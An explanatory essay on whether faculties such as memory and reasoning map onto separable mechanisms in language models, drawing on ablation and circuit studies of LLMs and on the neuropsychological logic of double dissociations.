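# Do human cognitive faculties correspond to separate mechanisms inside AI models?

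## What would it mean for a faculty to have its own mechanism?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. People describe them in words made for human minds, saying that a model remembers a fact, reasons through a proof, perceives what is in a picture, or knows or doesn't know its own limits. Psychologists call broad abilities of this kind faculties. Each faculty might have its own mechanism in the model, meaning a set of parts that researchers could find and switch off while everything else kept working. Or the words might only classify the model's outputs, without matching anything inside it. Researchers can test this because they can read and overwrite any number inside a model whose files they have, which nobody can do with a brain.

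A model that answers 43 to the question "What is 17 + 26?" may be remembering or reasoning. It is remembering if it met this sum in training, perhaps many times, and stored the answer, as a person stores the name of a capital city. It is reasoning if it uses a procedure that works for any two numbers, including pairs it never met. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats multi-digit addition as a test bed for whether models learn general procedures or memorise patterns. Since the answer is 43 either way, if there is a difference between remembering and reasoning here, it has to lie in what happened between the question and the answer.

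### Faculties as a list of abilities

In its strong form, the division of the mind into faculties is a claim about mechanisms, meaning the parts that produce a behaviour and how they interact. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) defined faculty psychology as the view that many fundamentally different kinds of psychological mechanism are needed to explain mental life. The lists of faculties now used for AI make weaker claims.

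The most detailed comes from Google DeepMind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name eight basic faculties:

- perception: extracting and processing sensory information
- generation: producing outputs such as text, speech and actions
- attention: focusing cognitive resources on part of what is available
- learning: acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding
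- memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles
- metacognition: knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes
- executive functions: planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, that each draw on several of these. The purpose is to measure an AI system by giving it and a sample of adults the same tasks, then plotting where the system falls among the people on each faculty. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, has a comparable list of ten equally weighted domains, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from patterns in test scores.

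DeepMind's taxonomy, by Burnell and colleagues, classifies what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. For instance, they don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those are mechanisms of the human brain and an AI system may have nothing like them. They also expect AI systems to develop abilities that fit nowhere on the list. So we can't infer anything about a model's parts from a high reasoning score and a low memory score. The taxonomy does depend on mechanism in one place. Burnell and colleagues remark that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, and whether a model reached an answer by pattern matching depends on its internal workings.

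### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer of the model updates in turn. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token.

Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, so a head at the end of the question can retrieve what the stream holds at "17". MLP blocks process each token separately. Each block consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed pattern scaled by that number. After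 the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. If a model has memorised that 17 + 26 is 43, that fact is in the weights, while the 17 that somebody has just typed is in the activations. In ablation, the main experiment on mechanisms, researchers remove or overwrite the activations of chosen parts, without changing the weights, and see which abilities get worse.

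In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B adds, and found 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that block, that do the addition. The model represents a number as a set of positions on circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, uses 17 as its example, which sits at 1 on a circle of length 2, at 2 on a circle of length 5, at 7 on a circle of length 10 and at 17 on a circle of length 100. On the same circles, 26 sits at 0, 1, 6 and 26. To add 17 and 26, the neurons add the positions on each circle separately, which gives 1, 3, 3 (since 7 + 6 = 13 wraps round to 3) and 43. Goodfire suspects that the largest circle is imprecise and that the smaller ones help determine the exact value. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*,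 Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related representation in three mid-sized models, with numbers laid out along a helix.

This procedure is hard to classify as memory or reasoning. It works for sums in general, so the model isn't just recalling a stored answer to 17 + 26. But it differs from the column-and-carry method that children learn, and each small circle could be described as an addition table that the model has memorized. The account is also incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the signal tenfold to change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles.

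### Scores, activity, necessary parts, computations

People who call memory and reasoning "separate" in a model may mean that the model scores differently on the two, that different units become active for each, that each depends on parts the other doesn't need, or that the model computes its answers in different ways. Only the last is a claim about different mechanisms in the full sense, but people often support it with evidence for one of the others.

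Test scores are the weakest evidence that a faculty has its own mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers and to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It turns August into 8, adds 6, and turns 14 back into February. Yet for offsets of up to one full cycle, Feucht and colleagues measured 82 percent accuracy on months, 92 percent on weekdays and 97 percent on hours. A tester who saw only those scores might conclude that the model understands the clock better than the calendar. The researchers then took month prompts that the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and moved the activity at the relevant layer into an ordinary addition prompt. In 63 percent of these trials, the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the addition had worked and the conversion back to a month had failed.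 Scores also depend heavily on difficulty. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3 percent right over all sums up to 96. That gap within a single task is far bigger than the gap between months and hours.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and must supply "Matthew". It prefers the right name every time. In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them, which it does correctly 49.6 percent of the time. Although the tasks seem to require different skills, 25 of the 32 most important attention heads were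 the same in both. Some heads that suppress the wrong name in the first task were also active in the second, where they suppressed all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7 percent.

Differences in activity are better evidence, but they can still mislead. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the localizer, a tool from brain imaging that selects the units that respond more to one set of stimuli than to another. To find units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1 percent of units to zero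 in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. Accuracy fell no more than when they removed random units or the least responsive ones. Removing the mathematics units even lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. The stimulus sets were small, with ten stories of each kind, and better sets might improve the method. Still, a unit can respond strongly to a subject even if nothing later in the model depends on its response. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports the same problem with neurons for particular human languages. Ranking them by how strongly they fire gives a different result from ranking them by how much disturbing them changes the model's predictions.

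Instead of measuring activity, researchers can look directly for the parts of a model that a task depends on. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, some other tokens, then A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens are in ordinary text. For each frequency band, they extracted circuits, which are small subgraphs of the model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on the task. They extracted 75 circuits in total from five small research models called Pythia. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only about 37 percent of their combined connections. Each circuit also seemed necessary, since deleting it reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and almost to zero in the rest. Taken alone, these results would suggest that rare and common words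 have separate copying mechanisms.

The tests found no sign that models use separate mechanisms to copy rare and common words. Connections found for only one frequency band helped copying in the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as in their own. In all but the smallest model, the researchers could swap the internal state for a rare word with that for a common word without disrupting the copying. Running the same search twice on the same band gave circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) contains a theorem that helps to explain it. Under certain assumptions, if two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output, each yields a circuit that preserves accuracy. Even a correct map of the necessary parts may explain little. *The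 tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that a working display needs the video card, but not how the computer computes.

### What researchers might find

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, describe competing accounts of how a model might organise its abilities and add that each can be partly true. For the faculties, there are four possibilities to distinguish, and they differ in what should happen when someone removes part of the model.

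| Organisation | Expected effect of removing a part |
|---|---|
| One mechanism per faculty | Tasks of one faculty fail and tasks of the others survive |
| One shared mechanism | Tasks of every faculty suffer |
| Mechanisms that cut across faculties | Tasks that need one operation, such as adding or copying, fail in whatever faculty they occur; other tasks of the same faculties survive |
| Graded mixture | One faculty suffers most and others suffer to some degree |

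Separate mechanisms do exist, at least in models built to show them. As a check on their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained tiny transformers on two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt; after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not use of the table, while ablating the MLP blocks of the same layers did the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the two rules used different computations as well as different parts. However, these models had only two rules to learn, and a large model trained on most of the internet is under different pressures. Goodfire points out that a network has a limited number of parameters, which encourages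 reusing them across related tasks.

Llama's addition neurons look like a product of reuse, which is the third row. Working out which month comes six months after August requires calendar knowledge and arithmetic. Removing the neurons should impair the model's ability to answer that question and to do plain sums, but not its ability to solve a syllogism, even though sums and syllogisms both count as reasoning. Brains may not divide neatly by faculty either. According to *Language and/or memory*, capacities such as attention and memory map onto brain areas many-to-many, with one area serving several capacities and one capacity drawing on several areas.

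The first and last rows can be hard to tell apart in practice. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated the most important neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. If the 2.5 percent drop is negligible, this is close to one mechanism per domain. But two tasks in the same domain shared an average of only 12.9 percent of their top neurons, which is low for a single mechanism.

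### Separation in function and separation in place

Two abilities are separate in function if one can remove either and keep the other. They are separate in place if they use different pieces of the model. These are different properties, though people tend to assume they go together. A fixed location in the brain is only one of the nine features Fodor lists as typical of a mental module, and *Modularity in Cognition* argues that functional specialization was the main reason for talking about modules.

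Whether faculties have separate locations in a model depends on how finely one looks. Han and colleagues found that their four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) concentrate in the same middle-to-late layers but use largely different neurons within them.

Abilities can even use the same neurons and still be separable. Suppose one ability depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on their difference, and that on some input the activities are 5 and 3. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum from 8 to 3 and the difference from 2 to −3, which disrupts both abilities. Setting the activities to 1 and −1 instead brings the sum to zero and leaves the difference at 2, which disrupts only the first ability. This second intervention removes a direction, a particular combination of activities, rather than a single neuron. *Explicit Fuzzy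 Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer directions. Silencing a single neuron that tracked a grammatical feature barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the feature over many neurons and no single one was necessary.

Kean and Boix-Adsera removed directions from the residual stream, two dimensions out of 4,096 at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Google's Gemma-4-12B. Both models dropped to about chance at judging whether a short conditional argument is valid, but largely kept their performance on factual questions, working memory and multiplication. This ability was therefore separable from the others without having its own set of neurons. It is less clear whether the removed directions amount to a mechanism for logic. One dimension can encode little more than a verdict, valid or invalid, so the ablation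 may have erased the result of the inference and left intact the machinery that produced it.

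## What can damage reveal about the parts of a mind?

Many neuropsychologists infer what parts a healthy mind has from how brain injuries change what people can do. Researchers who ablate language models rely on much the same inference. The French physician Bouillaud proposed as early as 1825 that two activities are separate if damage can disrupt either of them without the other, according to Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*.

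The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the idea its modern form in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If it spares the ability to do so by touch, the result is a single dissociation. Teuber saw that this proves little, because sight may be the more fragile of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes. He wanted a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impairs touch and spares sight. Together the two lesions would make a double dissociation, which Teuber thought was the evidence needed for "conclusive proof". The philosopher Davies (2010) defends the method in *Double Dissociation* but thinks "conclusive proof" goes too far, and notes that Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out the logical gap by 1968.

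### The patients H.M. and K.F.

In 1953 surgeons treated a man known as H.M. for epilepsy by removing parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form new long-term memories of events, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. Psychologists in the 1960s could easily explain this as the loss of something that only long-term memory needed. In their dominant model, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory also needed everything that short-term memory needed.

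K.F. had the opposite problem, which that model ruled out. A severe head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned and retained pairs of words normally. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to her colleague Tim Shallice that K.F. had this combination, he told her it was theoretically impossible. They later published the case together, and opinion moved towards models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

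These two patients are part of the reason for dividing human memory into short-term and long-term stores, a division that DeepMind's taxonomy leaves out. Their cases are evidence against one particular model, in which information can reach the long-term store only through the short-term store. They don't show how many memory systems there are, or what else those systems share.

### One resource, two tasks

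A numerical example illustrates Teuber's worry about fragility. Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same resource, and A needs 60 units of it while B needs 100. Anyone with enough of the resource scores 100 percent, and anyone with too little scores in proportion to what they have. If a lesion destroys 40 of a patient's 100 units, the patient still scores 100 percent on A but only 60 percent on B. The lesion seems to have damaged a part of the mind that only B uses, even though no such part exists. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice called this a resource artefact. His example was a patient who can read common words but fails on rare ones. This pattern is no reason to think that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

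Whether a second patient with the opposite pattern settles the matter depends on what "opposite" means. Bates and colleagues describe two patients who have lost different amounts of a single resource. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On a second task, it hardly changes until about 30 percent of the resource has gone, and then it drops steeply. A patient who has lost 25 percent does better on the second task than on the first, and a patient who has lost 70 percent does better on the first. This looks like a double dissociation because each patient is better at a different task, even though the patients differ only in how much damage they have. The patient with the smaller loss outperforms the other on both tasks.

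Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. Suppose that after one lesion a patient scores 90 on A and 40 on B, and after a different lesion another patient scores 40 on A and 90 on B. If having more of the resource never lowers anyone's score on either task, the first patient's higher score on A means that the first patient has more of it left, and the second patient's higher score on B means that the second patient does. Both can't be true, so no single resource of this kind produced this pattern of scores, which is called a crossover.

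Clinicians often use a looser rule, under which each patient must be in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. That isn't enough, because the difference between the patients must also be reliable on both tasks. Say the lowest normal score is 90. One patient scores 100 on A and 89 on B, and another scores 60 on A and 91 on B. They satisfy the rule, but their scores on B differ by only two points, which could be noise. Damage to a single resource would give these results if mild damage lowered B by about ten points, and severe damage lowered A sharply but B no further.

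The proof also assumes that more of the resource helps with both tasks. If more of it helped with A and hurt B, one resource could produce a crossover. In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner addressed this by asking for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which the two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Showing this takes a third pair of scores. Suppose undamaged people score 100 on both tasks. The patient with 90 and 40 scores lower than they do on both, while the patient with 40 and 90 scores lower than the first patient on A and higher on B. If both scores depended on a single underlying quantity, they would have to move together in every comparison or in opposite directions in every comparison. Kadlec and van Rooij accept the reversed association as sufficient to infer at least two processes, but it doesn't identify them.

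### What a crossover leaves open

Suppose task A needs parts x and y, and task B needs parts y and z. Destroying x abolishes A and spares B, and destroying z does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the tasks share y, which might perform most of the computation for both. A needs x and B doesn't, but no part of this system is "the A faculty".

This could easily happen in a language model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same neurons for addition whether the problem is about months or weekdays. If the model used different parts to convert months and weekdays to and from numbers, a researcher could ablate each set of parts in turn and get a clean double dissociation. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for reasoning about months and weekdays, because the addition step is shared.

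Damage can impair either of two tasks and spare the other even when both tasks use all the same parts. Suppose task A needs 100 units from part p and 40 from part q, task B needs 40 from p and 100 from q, and each part supplies 100. A lesion that halves p leaves 50 units, which is enough for B but cuts A to 50 percent. Halving q spares A and cuts B to 50 percent. Davies calls these complementary resource artefacts. In this example, destroying either part completely would abolish both tasks and show that they share it, but nobody can do that to a patient.

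Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation in a system without distinct parts. One patient may have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and see perfectly at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse, but the cells that respond to those two places belong to one continuous map. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports an exercise in damaging a simple electrical system piece by piece, and argues that even when a system is made of modules, double dissociations typically fail to reveal what they are.

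### Lesions in artificial networks

From the late 1980s, psychologists could test these inferences on systems whose design they knew. They built connectionist networks, which were small forerunners of today's language models. In these networks, simple units pass activity along weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. The psychologists simulated brain damage by removing some of the units or connections.

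Much of this work concerned reading aloud. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives figures for two patients. K.T. could read every regular and invented word he was given, but only 47 percent of irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). W.B. could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that people read by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. Supporters of this view could add that no single mechanism would be able to read both irregular and invented words.

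In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland trained a single network on 2,897 one-syllable words, and it learned to pronounce more than 97 percent of them, including irregular words. It was worse than people at reading invented words, but a later network from David Plaut and colleagues read them about as well as healthy adults. The same connections could therefore produce behaviour that looks like memory as well as behaviour that looks like rule-following, much as Llama's addition neurons do.

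It is easier to show that one mechanism can perform two tasks than to show that damaging it produces the same deficits seen in patients. When Bullinaria lesioned single-route reading networks, he could reproduce K.T.'s deficit but not W.B.'s. Chater, who has collaborated with Bullinaria, concludes that W.B.'s kind of deficit is a problem for some of these networks even though it is only a single dissociation. He thinks each piece of evidence should be judged on its merits, with no special status for double dissociations.

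The best-known simulation, Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), concerned two more patients with reading problems. P.W. could read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract ones, while C.A.V. could read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones. If the word lists were comparable, this is a crossover, because C.A.V. did better than P.W. on abstract words and worse on concrete ones.

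Plaut used a network that he and Shallice had developed in *Deep dyslexia* (1993) to study patients who misread words as others with related meanings, such as "river" as "ocean". The network learned 40 words. Activity passed from 32 units for letters, through 10 intermediate units, to 98 units for features of meaning, and from there to units for sounds. The meaning units also exchanged activity with 10 "clean-up" units, and this loop refined the rough meaning produced by the path from the letters. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, so training made the loop better at correcting the rough meanings of concrete words.

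Davies reports what happened when Plaut lesioned the network in two places. Removing 20 percent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but relatively spared concrete words, which the clean-up loop can support. Removing 70 percent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet every connection in the network helped to process both kinds of word.

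Bullinaria thinks people have misread this result. The two lesion sites do different jobs, and he thinks the only dispute is whether to call them modules, a word he would rather drop. I agree with him about the dispute, but I think the result still matters for the question of faculties. The crossover correctly indicates that the network has at least two parts with different jobs. But someone who had only the scores would have named them the abstract-word part and the concrete-word part, when one actually makes a first guess and the other corrects it.

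Later work tested whether a double dissociation requires damage at two sites. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, used a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units, and trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They made ten copies of each version, giving 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, only concrete words suffered disproportionately. Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. Their criterion is generous, because it is met whenever some networks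 do worse on one kind of word and others on the other kind, even if the gap is no larger than one would expect by chance.

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow used a stricter criterion in a 2006 study that Davies describes. They trained one network to produce plurals and past tenses, then lesioned copies of it 13,720 times, removing a random 1 percent of the connections each time. They counted an ability as intact at 95 percent or more of its original level and as impaired at 50 percent or less. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 of the damaged networks, while the reverse happened in only one. So random damage to a single route can produce a double dissociation, but this is very rare.

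Some of these effects may disappear in bigger networks. Bullinaria found that in a small network, one unit can carry so much of the input to an output that it acts as a module, and losing it can produce a dissociation in either direction. As he added units, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task requires.

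Even so, he produced a crossover in a large network with no division of labour. In such networks, items are better protected from damage if they follow a rule that many other items follow, or if they appear often in training. He presented irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones, so that these two advantages nearly balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones, at rates that depended on whether he removed units or connections. He could therefore produce a crossover by choosing the right amount of each kind of damage. The proof about a single resource doesn't rule this out, because removing units and removing connections don't reduce one common quantity. The crossover took careful tuning, but the balance between regularity and frequency is realistic. Irregular words tend to survive in a language only if people use them often,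 so any model trained on ordinary text is exposed to the same mixture.

### Do the undamaged parts carry on as before?

This reasoning assumes that when one part fails, the others go on working as they did. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, named this the locality assumption and argued against it. If the parts of the mind constantly exchange information, damage to one changes what the others receive. Suppose part x sends y a signal that y uses to settle on an answer. After damage to x, a task may fail because y settles on wrong answers, even though y itself is undamaged. The impairment then reflects how the whole damaged system behaves, so we can't find out what x did simply by subtracting the impairment from the normal system.

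As Medler (2005) points out, the idea of locality fits naturally with Fodor's picture of the mind as a set of isolable modules, though one can be true without the other. Plaut replied to Farah in a commentary titled *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). In *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption* (1997), Crusio found Farah's case convincing but complained that she offered no other way to do the research. He proposed studying natural differences between individuals in anatomy and behaviour.

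Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, defends a version of the assumption that he calls subtractivity, which holds that brain damage can remove or impair components of the mind but can't add new ones. Under subtractivity, a patient can still find a new way to do an old task, as long as it uses components that were there before the damage. So a good score after an injury may not come from the mechanism that produced good scores before it.

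Relearning complicates the evidence further, because patients often improve quickly after an injury and damaged networks also relearn quickly. According to Bullinaria, retraining on the original material usually widens a simple dissociation, since the network relearns fastest the items it first learned fastest. Where regularity and frequency have opposing effects, relearning could turn a double dissociation into a single one, or reverse the pattern in one patient. Two patients with the same lesion may therefore perform differently because one was tested a week after the injury and the other a year after.

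### How much a double dissociation should count

By 2003 there was enough doubt about double dissociations for the journal *Cortex* to run an issue on the subject, which opened with Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* In *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain* (2009), Karalyn Patterson and Plaut gave a gloomy assessment of the whole field. They argued that decades of work on selective deficits had taught us little about how the brain does its cognitive work, and they questioned the reliance on dissociations and single patients. Coltheart replied in *Lessons From Cognitive Neuropsychology for Cognitive Science* (2010). He conceded that this may well be true of the brain, but said the aim was to learn about the mind, meaning how cognition divides into components, however the brain implements them.

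I think Davies offers the better defence. He argues that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, need only evidence that favours one theory over another, so a double dissociation doesn't have to prove that the parts are separate. The simulations are useful because they add competing explanations, but they don't make the evidence worthless.

He makes the point with Bayes' theorem. Let T₁ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ the theory that each task has its own system, and DD the finding that two patients doubly dissociate. Then

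P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio is how plausible one theory was relative to the other before the finding. The ratio before it, the likelihood ratio, is how much the finding should change that judgement.

Davies imagines a brain with only two locations. If one system performs both tasks, he sets the chance that two patients doubly dissociate at 0.001. If there are two systems, they may both be spread over the whole brain, which leaves the chance at 0.001, or each may have its own location. With separate locations, the chance is 0.1 if the patients' lesions are in different places and zero if they are in the same place. Davies treats these alternatives as equally likely, so the overall chance with two systems is ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.05, or 0.0255. A double dissociation is therefore 25.5 times as likely with two systems as with one. If a scan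 shows that the lesions are in different places, the 0.05 becomes 0.1 and this likelihood ratio rises to 50.5.

These numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning. Someone who initially thought a single system 100 times more likely would still think it about four times more likely after updating on a ratio of 25.5. The extra support from the scan also depends on the two patients having the same functions in the same places. If the two locations were as likely to be swapped between the patients as not, the scan would add nothing.

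### Which patients, and how many

The calculation also assumes that the two patients weren't chosen because they dissociate. From the Plunkett and Bandelow study, Davies estimates that two damaged networks picked at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. But someone who searched all 13,720 damaged networks for the most striking pair would always find one. Published cases in neuropsychology are more like the result of that search than a random draw, because the patients with the clearest dissociations become famous. By 1993 researchers had described more than thirty patients with deep dyslexia, who typically read concrete words better than abstract ones, but Plaut and Shallice knew of only one patient, C.A.V., who read abstract words better.

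That imbalance is evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route may well produce one kind of dissociation far more often than the other, as theirs did by 126 to 1, and that a theory with separate routes gives no particular reason to expect this. A journal article about one remarkable pair of patients doesn't show how often each kind of dissociation occurs.

How unusual a gap between a patient's scores on two tests is also depends on how closely the tests are correlated. Bates and colleagues point out that even a modest gap is unusual if the tests normally give almost the same result, while a large gap between two loosely related tests may mean nothing. They examined scores from patients in a Rome hospital on four pairs of tests, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. When they ignored the correlation, they missed many dissociations, especially where it was high. Unreliable tests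 cause false dissociations instead, because noise lowers the correlation and produces gaps by itself.

Averaging over many patients, instead of picking out a few, can hide the impairments each one has. If one patient scores 100 on A and 20 on B, and another scores 20 on A and 100 on B, their average is 60 on both, which describes a mild general impairment that neither patient has. Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that researchers may average patients only if the damage is the same in every respect that matters to the theory, which they can't know in advance. This is why cognitive neuropsychology came to rely on single cases, and therefore on the striking ones.

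### What changes when the patient is a model

Several of these difficulties disappear with a language model. A researcher knows the model's scores before the damage, but rarely knows a patient's. The damage is exact, so it doesn't accidentally include neighbouring parts. It is also reversible, so a researcher can ablate one part, restore it, and then ablate another. Both halves of a double dissociation can therefore come from the same model, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that two brains have the same layout. The model can't slowly relearn a lost ability, because its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Ablating directions can also separate functions that share neurons, which ordinary brain lesions can't do.

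Researchers can now avoid selective reporting by reporting every ablation they tried, along with random ablations of the same size, but they may not. A model has far more candidate parts than a clinic has patients, and searching thousands of parts for the one that best separates two tasks will find some separation, even if only by chance. The separation should at least hold up on questions that weren't used in the search.

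Differences in difficulty remain just as much of a problem. Kean and Boix-Adsera's result for conditional arguments is, on its own, a single dissociation, and judging such arguments might simply be more fragile than the abilities that survived, such as multiplication. An ablation that damaged multiplication but left the judging of arguments intact would be strong evidence against this explanation, particularly if the scores crossed over.

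Farah's objection also applies to models. Every later layer of a transformer normally receives the ablated part's output, so ablation changes their input, and the rest of the model may behave strangely or partly make up for the loss. The results also depend on how the model is damaged, as they did when Bullinaria removed units in one case and connections in another. A result from one model may not hold for another, though it is mildly encouraging that the ten networks Malharin and colleagues trained from different starting weights responded to damage in much the same way.

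Tasks A and B may still depend on a shared part y, but in a model researchers can test for one. Nobody could have searched the brains of H.M. and K.F. for a component that both kinds of memory need. In a model, after finding x and z, researchers can ablate other parts and see whether removing any of them impairs both tasks. If so, that part might perform the operation that the tasks have in common, or something as general as reading the question. Testing the model on a third task that involves reading but neither A nor B would help to tell which.

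## How are the parts behind a task found and switched off?

Researchers who look for separate mechanisms in language models start with tasks much narrower than a faculty. A common one is subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", English requires a plural verb such as "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. If a model has a mechanism for language, agreement should depend on it. Researchers therefore try to find the parts that agreement depends on, switch them off, and see what else the model can no longer do.

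### Choosing the task and the pairs

The model has to be able to do the task, because otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that five models got subject-verb agreement right 92 to 98 percent of the time. A model was right if it gave more probability to verbs that agree with the subject than to verbs that don't. After "The keys on the cabinet", it would be unfair to require "are" as the single most likely next word, because "that" could also come next.

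Each item is a minimal pair, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". Researchers call one input clean and the other corrupted, though both are grammatical. Han and colleagues kept a pair only if the model got both halves right, and used a task only if the model did so on at least 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would get 25 percent. GPT-2, a small, old model, got 3 percent on formal reasoning, mostly because it rated the same answer as more likely for both inputs. Scoring the halves separately would have given it about 50 percent and hidden this problem.

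The choice of pair also determines what the search can find. Both sentences are in English, mention a cabinet and have the same length. A part that behaves identically on both drops out of the comparison, even if the model couldn't read either sentence without it. What remains are the parts that carry the difference between "keys" and "key" through to the verb. To measure that difference, researchers use a number that varies smoothly, such as

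m = P(plural verbs) − P(singular verbs)

A confident model has m near 1 on the clean sentence and near −1 on the corrupted one.

### Selecting units by their activity

Neuroscientists find language areas in the brain with localizers, which compare brain activity on sentences and on lists of non-words. Jamaa and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this comparison to language models in 2024, and that ablating (switching off) the units they selected significantly impaired the models' performance on linguistic tasks.

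Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a localizer for 67 grammatical phenomena, including agreement. They contrasted grammatical sentences with ungrammatical partners, as one might contrast "The keys on the cabinet are old" with "The keys on the cabinet is old". For every unit in the residual stream, they recorded the size of the activation at the last token, ignoring its sign, and computed Welch's t:

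t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of sentences in each set. If a unit averages 2.0 on 500 grammatical sentences and 1.5 on 500 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, its t is about 7.9. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the 1 percent of units with the highest t.

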